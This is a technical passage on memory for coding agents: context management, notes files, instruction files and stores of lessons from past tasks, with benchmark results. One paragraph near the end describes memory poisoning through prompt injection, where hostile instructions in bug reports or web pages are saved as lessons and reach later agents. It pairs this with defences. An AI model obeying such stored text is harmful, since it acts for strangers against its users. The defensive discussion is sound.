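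MemGPT divides the window into fixed instructions, a block of notes that the model can edit, and a queue of recent messages. The harness also saves every message in a database. When the prompt fills a set share of the window, such as 70%, the harness inserts a warning, and the model can copy anything important into its notes or into a second database. When the window is full, the harness replaces a large batch of messages in the queue with a summary. The model can still search the first database for the originals.

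With a 200,000-token window, the migration would trigger that warning at step 50, while the whole changelog was still in context. The window would fill 24 steps later, so the agent would have time to save the line about seconds if it recognized that the line mattered.

Packer and colleagues tested MemGPT on chat and documents, not on code. In one test, a user asked about something from five earlier conversations. GPT-4 answered 32.1% of the questions correctly from a summary of those conversations, and 92.5% with MemGPT. The questions referred openly to the past, which cued the model to search, whereas a timeout setting gives no such cue. MemGPT later grew into a platform called Letta, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026).

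Holt, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2023), in *L2MAC*, used an external store to write whole programs. A control program, which is not itself a language model, runs this loop:

1. The model turns the user's request into a list of instructions, and the control program saves the list outside the window.
2. The control program empties the window, then loads the next instruction and a summary of the work on the previous one.
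3. The model gets a list of file names, asks for the files it needs, and creates or rewrites files.
4. The control program checks the new code for syntax errors, runs the unit tests that the model has written, and returns any errors for the model to fix.
5. If the window is about to overflow, the model summarises its progress, including which files to read next, and the control program restarts the same instruction from that summary.
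6. When the model reports that the instruction is finished, the control program repeats the checks. If the code passes, the model writes a summary and the loop returns to step 2.

Every file has to be short enough for the model to read and rewrite it within one window. File names also matter because the model chooses which files to open from their names alone.

Holt and colleagues asked for each of three small web applications ten times and measured the share of requested features that worked. GPT-4 on its own had the same tools. AutoGPT, a popular agent of the time, condensed the user's request to six sentences and kept a running summary of its actions.

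| Application | GPT-4 alone | AutoGPT | L2MAC | Lines of code, L2MAC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Link shortener | 53.6% | 25.3% | 91.6% | 330 |
| Social network | 19.5% | 33.3% | 82.4% | 395 |
| Chat | 11.0% | 23.1% | 59.4% | 374 |

The gaps are large, but GPT-4 scored the programs by reading their code, and the programs are short. At 20 tokens a line, even the social network would come to about 7,900 tokens, so the finished code would just have fitted in GPT-4's window, though the work of producing it would not.

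The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the store from that of the checks, which probably account for part of the gain. There is some direct evidence that the store helped, though. AutoGPT could also read files, but it often forgot the ones it had created many steps earlier and usually wrote each file only once. L2MAC updated old files because their names were always in the model's context. Holt and colleagues acknowledge that listing every name limits how large the codebase can grow.

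L2MAC would lose the user's ban on one folder. It writes its instructions at the start and runs without human input, so it cannot receive a message sent at step 5.

### What coding agents keep now

Today's agents can write to any file in their workspace, so they usually keep notes in plain text files. A plan file lists the steps of a job, and a progress file records which ones are finished. Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code each have a built-in tool for keeping such a list.

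Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a more general version for developers who build their own agents. Claude gets a directory called /memories and six commands: view, create, replace text, insert, delete and rename. The developer's program carries out each command, so the files can be stored on disk, in a database or anywhere else.

None of the six commands searches the text of the files, so Claude finds information by listing the directory and picking a file by its name, much as in L2MAC. To compensate, the service automatically adds an instruction to the system prompt. Claude must look at the directory before doing anything else and record its progress because "Your context window might be reset at any moment".

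Anthropic recommends using the tool together with compaction and keeping in files whatever must survive a summary. For software projects that last several sessions, it suggests that the agent use the first session to create a progress log, a checklist of features, and a pointer to any script that starts the project. The agent begins each later session by reading these files and ends it by updating the log. It should work on one feature at a time and tick it off only after testing it end to end. Otherwise the log would list unfinished work as done, and the agent would have little reason to check it in the next session.

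Some products write notes without being asked. Claude Code can keep its own notes on a project and load the start of them in each new session. The version of Codex that came with GPT-6 Astra can carry notes across several windows. Automatic loading finds the notes and reads them back, but the model still decides what to write, and somebody still has to remove notes that are no longer true.

#### The repository as a store

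The repository is the largest external store a coding agent has, and often the most reliable. Agents are good at searching it, and because an edit replaces the old text, a file always shows its current contents. In CompAct-Bench, saved edits alone were enough for agents to finish fixing most of the bugs after their context was cut late in the task.

Version history also records how the code changed. If the agent commits its work after each file, it can list the commits in a later session to see which files are done, compare any two versions, and undo a change that broke something. A commit message can give the reason for a change, which the code may not show.

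The repository lacks information about work that hasn't happened yet. The migration's history contains many finished edits but no entry for the file that sets the timeout. An agent can partly fix this by putting facts into the code. If at step 30 it writes a helper with a parameter called `timeout_seconds`, anyone who uses the helper later will see the unit. A test that fails for any timeout over 60 would be safer, because it would catch a mistake in the unit even if the agent never looked at the helper.

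### A handoff note for step 140

Suppose the harness has already summarised the history twice, and the agent has kept a notes file throughout. A good version of that file, just before the timeout edit, might look like this:

```
PAYMENTS MIGRATION, library v1 to v2 (updated after step 139)

User's rules, word for word
- "Don't change anything in legacy/."

Facts for the remaining files
- Timeouts: v1 = milliseconds, v2 = SECONDS. 3000 becomes 3.
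  Source: library changelog. No test covers this.

Done, tests passing
- refunds/ and invoices/ (commits starting "v2:")

Next
- gateway/client.py still sets timeout=3000.
- Then search for other uses of "timeout" outside legacy/.

Not yet checked
- The helper in common/http.py may still expect milliseconds.

Tried and dropped
- Running v1 and v2 side by side. Both claim the same plug-in name.
```

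This takes around 200 tokens, few enough for the harness to load it after every compaction. The user's rule is quoted because summaries tend to reword instructions, and an agent may follow the new wording. The helper has its own heading because summaries also tend to turn guesses into conclusions. The failed attempt is included because nothing else on disk records it.

Recording that the timeout rule came from the changelog matters as much as recording the rule itself. The agent can then reopen the changelog when it needs more detail, so it isn't limited to a fixed summary.

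The example relies on hindsight, because an agent reading the changelog at step 12 doesn't know that a timeout is coming. It would do better to copy every breaking change into its notes than to guess which ones will matter. Thirty such lines would take up about 600 tokens, a quarter of what one ordinary step adds.

### A record kept by the harness

An agent responsible for its own notes can forget to write them or get them wrong. But the harness can record some facts about a session without using a model. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, August 2026) describes a system called Ledger that does this, tracking which parts of which files the agent has read, which files have changed since, and which commands the agent has run.

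Ledger uses the record twice in each step. Before the model acts, Ledger adds a short list to the end of the prompt showing which files the agent has seen and whether each reading is still current. It rebuilds the list every time but doesn't change the earlier text, so the prompt cache still works. After the model proposes a command, Ledger checks whether it would repeat earlier work. If the agent asks to read an unchanged file whose text is still in its context, Ledger points to that text instead of running the command. If the agent repeats the request, it gets the file. If the agent reruns a test without having edited anything, Ledger runs it but adds a note that the result may be the same.

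Wang and colleagues ran all 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified with and without Ledger, using mini-swe-agent, a very simple harness, and Codex.

| Harness and model | Resolved, without / with | Total cost, without / with | Repeat reads of unchanged text, without / with |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| mini-swe-agent, GPT-5 mini | 56.2% / 64.2% | $23.60 / $16.78 | 1,875 / 1,421 |
| mini-swe-agent, MiniMax M2.5 | 75.8% / 81.0% | $34.31 / $23.39 | 5,840 / 3,790 |
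| Codex, MiniMax M2.5 | 74.8% / 78.2% | $30.18 / $22.82 | 5,097 / 4,784 |

All three gains in resolve rate are statistically significant. Few of the methods that delete or summarise history raised the resolve rate, so a gain of 3 to 8 points together with a saving of 24% to 32% is unusual.

Why Ledger works is less clear. When Wang and colleagues switched off one half at a time, GPT-5 mini did about equally well with only the list (64.0%) or only the checks on commands (64.2%). MiniMax got most of its gain from the checks, scoring 80.4% with them alone and 77.0% with the list alone. The list did more to shorten the runs, and on its own it cut MiniMax's input by 45%. Less rereading can't be the whole explanation, because on Codex repeat reads fell by only 6% while the cost fell by 24%.

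Ledger records that the agent read the changelog, but not what it found there. By step 140 the agent has edited many other files, so Ledger's list would mark that reading as possibly out of date. The mark would be wrong, since nobody has edited the changelog, but it might lead the agent to open the file again.

### Reminding a small model of its last finding

In *One Run Is Not Enough* (November 2026), Renor tested a simpler kind of automatic reminder and found no measurable effect. The agent used Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open model, and had a subagent called the explorer to answer questions about the code. The harness compacted the conversation whenever a prompt reached 14,336 tokens. In the memory condition, the harness then put the explorer's latest answer back into the prompt, along with any notes the agent had written.

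Each of 98 tasks from four Python projects ran once with the reminder and once without.

| Tasks | Solved with reminder | Solved without |
|---|---:|---:|
| First 48 | 29 | 25 |
| Next 50 | 18 | 23 |
| All 98 | 47 | 48 |

A researcher who stopped after 48 tasks could have reported a gain of 8 points. Renor had run those tasks twice without any reminder, and 9 of the 48, or 19%, had a different result the second time. At that rate, chance alone would typically shift a comparison by about 6 points on 48 tasks, 4 points on 98 and 2 points on 500. Ledger's gains of 8.0 and 5.2 points are well above this noise, but its 3.4-point gain on Codex is closer to it, and the results of many smaller memory tests fall within it.

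Reminders could still have a modest benefit, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 6. The reminder tested was also narrow, because it brought back only the latest finding. In the migration, it would bring back the explorer's most recent report but not the much earlier changelog.

Renor's observations of what the agents did are more useful than the score. The harness prompted the model to write notes after each edit and each answer from the explorer, yet only 6 of the first 48 runs with memory contained a note. The automatic part put something back at only 47% of compactions on one set of machines and 65% on the other, because it often had nothing to deliver. The feature also added about 2,000 tokens to every request, so the window filled sooner, and in one group of 16 tasks compactions rose from 23 to 45.

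A larger model may be better at keeping notes, and Anthropic's standing instruction to Claude is much more forceful than an ordinary request. Still, anyone who adds a notes file to an agent should check whether the agent writes in it before attributing any improvement to the file.

### Instruction files

People usually decide what goes in an instruction file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and the harness loads it in every session, so the agent doesn't have to take notes or look for them. Claude Code also reloads the main file after summarizing the conversation, which makes it one of the safest places for a fact the agent must have late in a long task.

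Agents follow instruction files, and a correct written standard led them to use better coding practices in tests by Mohammadi and colleagues. More than 60,000 public repositories contain such a file, and the makers of the main agents recommend writing one. Several agents have a command that generates one.

#### Do they help agents finish tasks?

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, ran the largest of the controlled tests here. SWE-bench's projects have no instruction files, so they built a second benchmark, CTXBENCH, from 138 real changes to 12 less popular Python projects whose developers had written instruction files. Each agent tried every task with no file, with a file generated by its own model, and with the developers' file.

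| Agent | Resolved: no file | Resolved: model's file | Resolved: developers' file | Cost per task: none / model's / developers' |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% | $1.15 / $1.33 / $1.30 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% | $0.38 / $0.57 / $0.54 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% | $0.18 / $0.20 / $0.19 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% | $0.13 / $0.15 / $0.15 |

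On average, the developers' files raised the resolve rate by 2.4 points and the generated ones lowered it by about 2, but either change could be due to chance. The gap of roughly 4 points between the two kinds of file is statistically significant, though only just (*p* = 0.038). On 300 SWE-bench problems, where only generated files were available, the average resolve rate fell by half a point. Gloaguen and colleagues concluded in an earlier abstract, which people still quote, that these files "generally reduce" success. In the current version, they claim only that the files don't generally help.

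The increase in cost is much more certain. Generated files raised costs by 20% on SWE-bench and 23% on CTXBENCH, and developer-written files raised them by about 19%. The text of the files accounts for a small part of this. The average developer-written file had 641 words, or about 850 tokens, which would add around five cents to the 140-step migration at a cached rate of $0.40 per million tokens. Most of the increase comes from agents following the instructions in the files. They ran more tests, searched more and read more files. They used uv, a Python tool, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise.

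Most generated files contain an overview of the codebase, but these overviews didn't help agents reach the relevant files sooner. GPT-5.1 mini took longer, because it searched for the instruction file and reread it although the text was already in its context. Generated files seem to fail mainly because they repeat what is written elsewhere. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all the other documentation from the projects, the generated files raised the resolve rate by 2.7% on average and did better than the files developers had written. A project with no documentation may therefore benefit from a generated file.

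The study's design may understate how much instruction files help. A model rewrote every task description to be precise, which made the tasks much easier. When Gloaguen and colleagues rewrote SWE-bench's descriptions in the same way, GPT-5.2's score without a file rose from 57.0% to 70.8%. A user who gives an agent one vague sentence may therefore get more from an instruction file than these agents did. Passing tests is also a poor measure of whether code follows a project's conventions, and getting agents to follow them is a common reason for writing the file.

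#### Speed and wasted work

One study did find a benefit. Lulla, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, 2026) ran agents on 124 changes from 10 repositories. With the file present, the median running time was 29% lower and output tokens were 17% lower. This is hard to reconcile with the extra steps that Gloaguen and colleagues measured. The choice of statistic may explain part of the difference, because a few very long runs can raise an average without affecting a median. The two studies also used different projects and instruction files.

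*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared no context file, the full file in the prompt, and a set of wiki pages that the agent could open on demand. Over 288 runs, Claude Code passed 53% to 56% of the time and Codex 53% to 59%, with no clear effect from any version. With only 17 tasks, the study would often miss even a 30-point difference, so it adds little evidence on correctness.

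In the near misses Khatri examined, the agent had chosen the wrong design or wired a check incorrectly, and no fact about the project would have fixed that. In one project, however, the file warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the whole suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner. This result comes from only five tasks, but it makes sense because an agent can't learn how slow a test suite is by reading the code.

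Khatri suggests that earlier studies disagreed because each used a different family of agents. That can't be the full explanation, because Gloaguen and colleagues tested both Codex and Claude Code.

#### Trimming the file for newer models

Since September 2026, OpenAI has advised cutting these files down. In *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra*, Provencher recommends checking each line of AGENTS.md to see whether the work still needs it. Older models needed prompting to run tests, but Astra runs them anyway, so the same instruction can now cause unnecessary testing. An instruction to read many documents before every edit is excessive for fixing a typo. Astra also follows strongly worded limits closely, so it may stop where the user would have been happy for it to continue.

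Provencher gives no measurements, but Gloaguen and colleagues' data are consistent with this view. When they removed the section on testing from generated files, GPT-5.2's cost per task fell by 21% on CTXBENCH and 16% on SWE-bench, with no significant change in the resolve rate.

Some additions are still worthwhile. Provencher suggests telling Astra that the local tests can't touch production, so that it can run them and fix failures without asking each time. Contributors may also use different models, and a line that Astra doesn't need may still help a weaker one. For guidance that only some tasks need, OpenAI prefers a skill, a separate file that the model opens when a short description in its context seems to match the job. This saves room, but the model again has to find the guidance it needs. If a project has too many skills, Codex shortens their descriptions, which gives the model less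 information for choosing one.

#### What belongs in the file

An instruction file is the right place for a fact that matters to many tasks, stays true for a long time, and would be slow or impossible to learn from the code. The case is stronger still if the agent wouldn't know to look for it. For the payments repository, that gives roughly this division:

| Fact | Where to keep it | Why |
|---|---|---|
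| The full test suite takes 20 minutes | Instruction file | The agent would learn this only by waiting |
| Library timeouts are in seconds | Instruction file | The model's training favors milliseconds, and a wrong value gives no error |
| One folder is off limits during the migration | Task notes, in the user's words | It isn't written in the code and ends with the job |
| Which files are already converted | Commits and the progress file | It changes every few steps |
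| Which files import the library | Nowhere; search the code | One search gives a current answer |
| How the folders are arranged | Nowhere; list them | Written overviews didn't help agents find files |

If the ban on the folder is permanent, it belongs in the instruction file too, and ideally a setting in the harness should enforce it.

The line about seconds should stay in the file after the migration ends. The next agent to add a payment service will have the same training, so it will start with the same wrong unit, and it may not open the files that show the right one. Somebody then has to keep the line up to date. If version 3 of the library goes back to milliseconds and nobody edits the file, agents will probably still follow the old line, as they did with other outdated standards, and set a three-second timeout to three milliseconds.

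## Storing lessons from earlier attempts and tasks

A notes file can carry an agent through one job. When the payments migration ends, though, the next agent in the repository may repeat the same searches and the same mistakes. Developers use experience memory to prevent this, supplying an agent with records of earlier work. The term covers three different practices:

- A retry note explains why an attempt failed, and the agent reads it before trying the same task again.
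- A code library keeps functions or scripts that worked, so that the agent can run them again.
- A lesson states something the agent learned on one task that may help with a different one.

Checking whether a retry succeeded or a stored function still runs is fairly easy, but a lesson is harder to check because it can be true and still not apply to the new task.

### Reflexion and the retry note

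Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, gave retry notes their best-known form. For programming problems, the loop works like this:

1. The model writes a function.
2. It also writes up to six tests, and the harness runs them.
3. If a test fails, the model explains in words what went wrong and what to change.
4. The model tries again with its failed code, the test results and the explanation in the prompt.

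The loop ends when the tests pass or the attempts run out.

With this loop, GPT-4 solved 91% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, compared with 80% in a single attempt. That was the best published result at the time. On MBPP, a similar set, its score fell from 80% to 77%, apparently because the tests it wrote for itself were weaker. The loop stops as soon as those tests pass, and 16% of the MBPP solutions that passed were wrong, compared with 1% on HumanEval.

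The comparison was uneven because the baseline got one attempt and no tests. Shinn and colleagues partly addressed this on 50 hard HumanEval problems translated into Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt, 60% with tests but no written explanation, 52% with explanations but no tests, and 68% with both. The explanation seems to help when there are tests, although the 8-point gain is only four problems. The model still saw its failed code when it had no explanation, so the experiment didn't test simply starting again.

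Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, ran that test on HumanEval. They called GPT-4 up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time, and stopped when the example tests passed. This was about as accurate as the best complex agent they tried, and Reflexion cost over 50% more.

#### Does seeing the failed attempt help?

In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) examined the parts of a retry separately, giving three small models up to eight retries on each of 378 MBPP problems.

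| What the model saw on each retry | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No retries allowed | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| The task only | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| The task and its failed program | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| The same, with the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with a written diagnosis | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The smallest model seems to score 12 points higher with test feedback than with no retries, but 6 points lower than when it starts afresh. Verma attributes this shortfall to anchoring. Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one on 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started afresh. Writing a diagnosis weakened this tendency but used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many output tokens as starting afresh.

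The loss shrank as the models' first attempts got better, so it may disappear in strong models. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) found that repairing the failed program matched or beat fresh attempts on HumanEval for all but the smallest of four models, and used fewer tokens. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) had found that repair didn't always beat fresh attempts on the same budget.

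Each of these problems requires one short function, which is quick to write again. A fresh attempt at the payments migration would repeat 140 steps and cost about $14 for the input, even with perfect caching, so a note that saves some of the searching is more useful there. Neither kind of retry would correct the timeout, because no test fails and the agent gets no other signal to try again.

### Voyager's library of programs

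*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays Minecraft by writing programs. When a separate call to GPT-4 confirms from the state of the game that a program has completed its task, such as making a stone shovel, the agent adds the program to a library. For each new task, the harness finds the five programs whose descriptions best match the agent's plan and puts them in the prompt. The model can write new programs that call these, so complicated skills build on simple ones.

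Wang and colleagues tested the library by moving the agent to a new world with an empty inventory and giving it four unfamiliar tasks, with three attempts at each. With the library, the agent succeeded in all 12 attempts, taking about 18 to 21 rounds of prompting. Without it, the agent succeeded in 11 but took about 26 to 36 rounds, so the library's main benefit was speed. AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts on its own but succeeded in 4 when given the library.

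A coding agent could do the same with a script that rewrites old refund calls during the migration. The script contains every detail of the method, and the agent can test it before relying on it. But a stored program can run without errors and still be wrong. If a helper passes a timeout in milliseconds to version 2 of the payments library, every service that reuses the helper gets the same faulty timeout.

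### How a lesson reaches a new task

Carrying a lesson to a different task takes five steps: recording, extracting, indexing, retrieving and inserting. Three systems show the main choices. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores general strategies from an agent's own runs. *Your Code Agent Can Grow Alongside You with Structured Memory* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes MemCoder, which learns from changes a project's developers made. *REM* (Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues, 2026) stores earlier bug fixes and controls how long each one stays in the context.

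| Step | ReasoningBank | MemCoder | REM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Each finished run, successful or not | The project's past commits | A fixed pool of 300 solved runs |
| Extract | A title, a one-sentence description and the advice | Keywords, problem, cause and solution, kept with the original commit | Files, functions, cause, fix and tests |
| Index | By meaning | By the meaning of the keywords and problem | By the meaning of the whole document |
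| Retrieve | The closest matches | The closest matches, which a second model puts in order | The five closest, from which a model picks one |
| Insert | In the system prompt | In reply to the agent's own searches | In a file the agent reads first |

ReasoningBank has no access to correct answers, so a model reads each trajectory and judges whether the run succeeded. ReasoningBank draws strategies from successful runs and warnings from failed ones, then adds them to the existing entries without merging or deleting any.

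To index by meaning, each system uses an embedding, a vector that a model computes from a text so that texts on similar subjects get vectors pointing in similar directions. For a new task with vector **q** and a stored entry with vector **e**, the usual measure of similarity is

cos(**q**, **e**) = (**q** · **e**) / (|**q**| |**e**|).

A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Comparing vectors is quick but crude, so MemCoder and REM pass the highest-scoring candidates to a second model.

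A similarity search can miss the lesson an agent needs. For example, if the next task is to add a payment service and the request doesn't mention timeouts or upgrades, a search at the start of the task may rank the lesson about seconds low. MemCoder's agent can search again partway through, but only if it detects a possible problem.

*SWE-Exp* (2025) also carries experience from one repair to the next. Its instructions for choosing the next action require the agent to take exact file paths and function names from the current code rather than guess them. The rule makes sense for any agent that reads old lessons, because the advice may still hold after the files have moved.

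### One lesson in three forms

Suppose the migrating agent copied the old timeout, the tests passed, and a developer caught the mistake in review. The raw trajectory would contain these entries among some 350,000 tokens of others:

```
 12  read  CHANGELOG.md        "Timeout values are now in seconds."
140  edit  gateway/client.py   kept timeout=3000
141  run   full test suite     all passed
     review comment            50-minute timeout; v2 counts seconds
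142  edit  gateway/client.py   timeout=3000 becomes timeout=3
```

A summary might read:

```
Migrated the payments repository to version 2. A reviewer found
that the timeout in gateway/client.py was too long, and the agent
corrected it. All tests pass.
```

And a general rule might read:

```
When upgrading a library, check whether any setting has changed
units. Tests may not catch the mistake.
```

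The raw trajectory keeps every detail but would overflow a 200,000-token window. In a larger window, the next agent would have to find five useful lines among thousands. The summary records that a timeout was too long but omits the cause, which was that the unit had changed. Its last sentence also suggests that the tests would catch such an error.

The rule no longer includes the library, the version or the unit for timeouts. It could help with other upgrades, but an agent adding a payment service isn't upgrading anything and may ignore it. A narrower rule, that version 2 of this library counts timeouts in seconds, would give that agent the answer, but it would be useless in most other projects and could become false with the next version.

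#### What REM found about form and timing

Chen and colleagues compared the forms on SWE-ContextBench Lite, a set of 99 bug-fixing tasks, each labeled with a related earlier run. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the correct run in different forms, so a poor search couldn't affect the result.

| Form of the earlier run | Approximate tokens | Bugs fixed, of 99 | Names from the text that the agent used |
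|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 23 | – |
| Raw trajectory | 111,000 | 24 | 27% |
| Summary | 390 | 23 | 46% |
| Structured document | 540 | 26 | 65% |

The names are file paths and identifiers, such as function names. The structured document describes the fix under four headings: where the fault was, what caused it, how the agent fixed it and how it checked the fix. Three extra bugs in single runs of 99 tasks could easily be luck, but the difference in how much of the text the agent used is much larger.

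REM's own documents are shorter, at about 270 tokens. A model writes them from the agent's text, its tool inputs and the user's messages, but not the tool results, so its input would not include the changelog line from step 12. In this example, the document would include the lesson only because the reviewer repeated it.

REM also holds back a second record, which contains the actual edits and checks from the old run. The harness supplies it the first time one of the agent's tests or checks fails, then removes it after one use. With this policy the agent fixed 27.6% of the bugs, averaged over three runs. It fixed 25.3% when it got the record at its first edit and 24.9% when the record stayed in context after a failure. With only the short document it fixed 26.9%, so the second record added little even with good timing. The harness wouldn't supply the record for the timeout edit, because every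 test passes.

### Learning from commit history

A project's commit history already records experience, including from work done before anyone used an agent. MemCoder stores each commit's message and code change, and has a model add keywords, a description of the problem, its likely cause and a summary of the solution. In tests on SWE-bench Verified, the agent could retrieve only commits older than the issue it was fixing, so it couldn't look up the developers' solution.

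Deng and colleagues also measured how much each part helped, using DeepSeek-V3.2:

- no history: 68.4% of bugs fixed
- original commits: 73.0%
- commits with the added descriptions: 76.4%
- the same, plus a subagent that writes tests and a checklist: 77.8%

The original commits, without any rewriting by a model, produced more than half of the 8-point gain from history. When the agent could search only once, returning more than eight entries improved results little further, and returning a very large number made them worse.

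The added descriptions can give the wrong cause for a change. If the commit that corrected the timeout had only the message "fix gateway timeout", the model would have to infer the cause from a change of 3000 to 3. It might correctly suggest a change of unit, or it might write that the service needed a shorter wait. Either explanation would then appear in the memory as the cause.

*Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory* (2025) uses history only to find the code that needs changing. It combines a memory of past commits with descriptions of what the currently active code does. The paper reports substantial improvements in locating the right code, but this doesn't guarantee that the agent will fix it correctly.

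### Choosing what to keep by the effort it saves

In the systems above, a designer or a model decides what makes a lesson useful. *CoReMem* (Li, Verma and colleagues, 2026) instead measured which content helps. Its agents worked through chains of tasks, each starting from the code the previous one left behind. The researchers gave an agent the full record of the previous task, then removed one kind of content at a time and counted how many more steps the next task took.

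Removing commands or repository text from the record of the earlier agent's work added steps to the next task, but removing the agent's reasoning or the body of its code changes saved tokens without adding steps. The resulting memory consists mainly of places to look, such as a file and line range, and commands to run, such as a particular test. Its typical saving in steps matched that of the full record, at 6% of the length.

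CoReMem then trains the model that reads the memory, while the model that writes it stays fixed. In each round of training, some attempts get the right memory, some get none, and one gets a memory from another repository. A successful attempt that took *n* steps earns *W* − *n*, where *W* is large enough that any success beats any failure. The value of the memory, *V*, is the average reward with it minus the average reward without it. Each step in an attempt with the right memory then gets the credit

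(*R* − *R̄*)/*s* + *ωV*/*s*.

*R* is the attempt's reward, *R̄* is the average for attempts with that memory, and *s* is a fixed scale. *ω* is 1 if the step used a location or command that came only from the memory, and 0 otherwise. Training makes such steps more likely when the memory helps and less likely when it does harm, which makes *V* negative. When given the wrong repository's memory, a 27-billion-parameter model wasted 2.1 steps if trained without the *V* term and 0.3 if trained with it.

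Like CompactionRL's training, this method would give no value to the line about seconds, which saves no steps and changes no test result.

### How much the systems gain

These are the main results from each system's own developers.

| System | Test | Model | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| ReasoningBank | WebArena | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| ReasoningBank | WebArena | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% |
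| ReasoningBank | WebArena | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% |
| MemCoder, history only | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 76.4% |
| REM | SWE-ContextBench Lite | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.9% | 27.6% |
| CoReMem, before training | ChainSWE | Qwen3.8-27B | 21.0% | 23.4% |
| CoReMem, after training | ChainSWE | Qwen3.8-27B | 21.0% | 25.7% |

On WebArena, which tests web browsing rather than coding, agents did better with Ouyang and colleagues' lessons than with two older kinds of memory, one that stores whole trajectories and one that stores routines from successful runs. With Claude, agents did slightly worse with the routines than with no memory.

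Li and colleagues also tested ReasoningBank on code. On ChainSWE, their test of successive repository tasks, it raised the untrained 27B model's score to 25.2%, more than CoReMem's own notes did before training. But writing and using the lessons took about 67,500 tokens per task, compared with 32,200 without memory and 28,500 for the trained CoReMem system.

After training, CoReMem gained 4.7 points over the baseline, but the comparison is partly unfair because the baseline model had neither memory nor training. Memory added 2.3 points to the trained model's score, so about half of the gain seems to come from training alone. The trained system also took 17% fewer steps than the baseline.

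REM's gain in bugs fixed appeared in all three runs but isn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.22). The savings are clearer, with token costs down 17% and average time from 11.9 to 8.8 minutes.

Chen and colleagues also tried REM's memory with five models. The three weakest gained 1 to 4 points from the short document. The two that fixed more than 47% of the bugs without memory did worse with every form of it, even when they got the correct earlier run. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5% to 39.4% with one form. Chen and colleagues suggest that an old solution interferes with the reasoning of an agent that would have found the fault anyway. Each model had only one run per condition, but the result is a good reason to test an agent without memory first. In Li and colleagues' test, however, CoReMem's notes left Opus's success rate unchanged. Experience memory does less well overall on benchmarks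 built by other researchers.

### When a stored lesson is wrong

A lesson can be correct when the agent saves it and become false later. If a team moves from one test runner to another, its commit history contains good examples of both, and a search by meaning doesn't favor the newer ones. ReasoningBank would keep an entry for each runner. Chen and colleagues didn't measure whether stored fixes stay useful over time, and their test used a fixed pool, so REM wasn't tested on replacing an old lesson with a new one.

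An agent can also save a wrong diagnosis. Suppose a payment request hangs because of the fifty-minute timeout, the agent blames the network, and the request happens to work after a restart. A model judging the run might record a success and save the rule "Payment requests hang when the network is unreliable. Restart the service." The next agent would have less reason to check the timeout. If its restart also worked, the memory would gain a second entry supporting the same mistake.

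Whether an agent's code passes its tests is poor evidence of whether the lesson drawn from the task is sound. In their survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out that a correct patch can produce an overgeneralized lesson, while a failed attempt can contain a useful diagnosis.

The third danger is a deliberate attack. Agents read text from strangers, such as bug reports, web pages and the documentation of outside packages, which may contain instructions meant to mislead them. If an agent saves such text as a lesson, the attack can outlast the session and reach agents that never read the original. Agents may also treat the text as more authoritative, because a system like ReasoningBank moves it from a tool result into the system prompt.

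Developers can reduce all three risks by storing a few extra details with each lesson:

```
Lesson:      Timeouts in the payments library are in seconds.
Applies to:  version 2
Source:      the library's changelog, confirmed in code review
Checked:     a request to a stalled test server gave up after 3 s
Expires:     when the library's major version changes
```

As in the handoff note, a lesson's recorded source points back to the original evidence. It also lets the harness treat a lesson from a stranger's bug report as information rather than an instruction. If a source turns out to be hostile, the team can find and delete everything that came from it. The recorded source has to be the original one, because an entry like "earlier agent session" wouldn't show where the text came from.

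Checking lessons before saving them works best for claims that a program can test, such as those about a unit or a command. Other lessons need a person's approval or evidence from more than one task. MemCoder, for example, adds an agent's solution to its memory only after a person has validated it. The drawback of waiting, as Zhou and colleagues note, is that the lesson isn't available in the meantime.

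A lesson's expiry condition should depend on whatever could make the lesson false. A date is easy to set but may remove a good lesson or keep a bad one for months. A condition tied to a version number or a change to a particular file is more precise. When the condition is met, the harness can trigger a new check before deleting the lesson.

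## Whether lessons from earlier tasks improve later ones

Most of the gains in the previous section come from developers' tests of their own memory systems. Other researchers have since tested many such systems on real repositories and found smaller gains and some losses. Their results are hard to compare, because a detail of task selection can affect the results more than the memory system does.

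### What a fair test needs

Suppose a team saves the lesson that version 2 of the payments library counts timeouts in seconds, and the next agent sets a timeout correctly. The lesson may not have helped, because the agent might have opened the changelog anyway. A fair test has to meet several conditions:

- The same agent does each task with memory and without it, using the same model, tools and budget.
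- The earlier tasks really came earlier. The record of a later task may describe the very change the agent is supposed to make.
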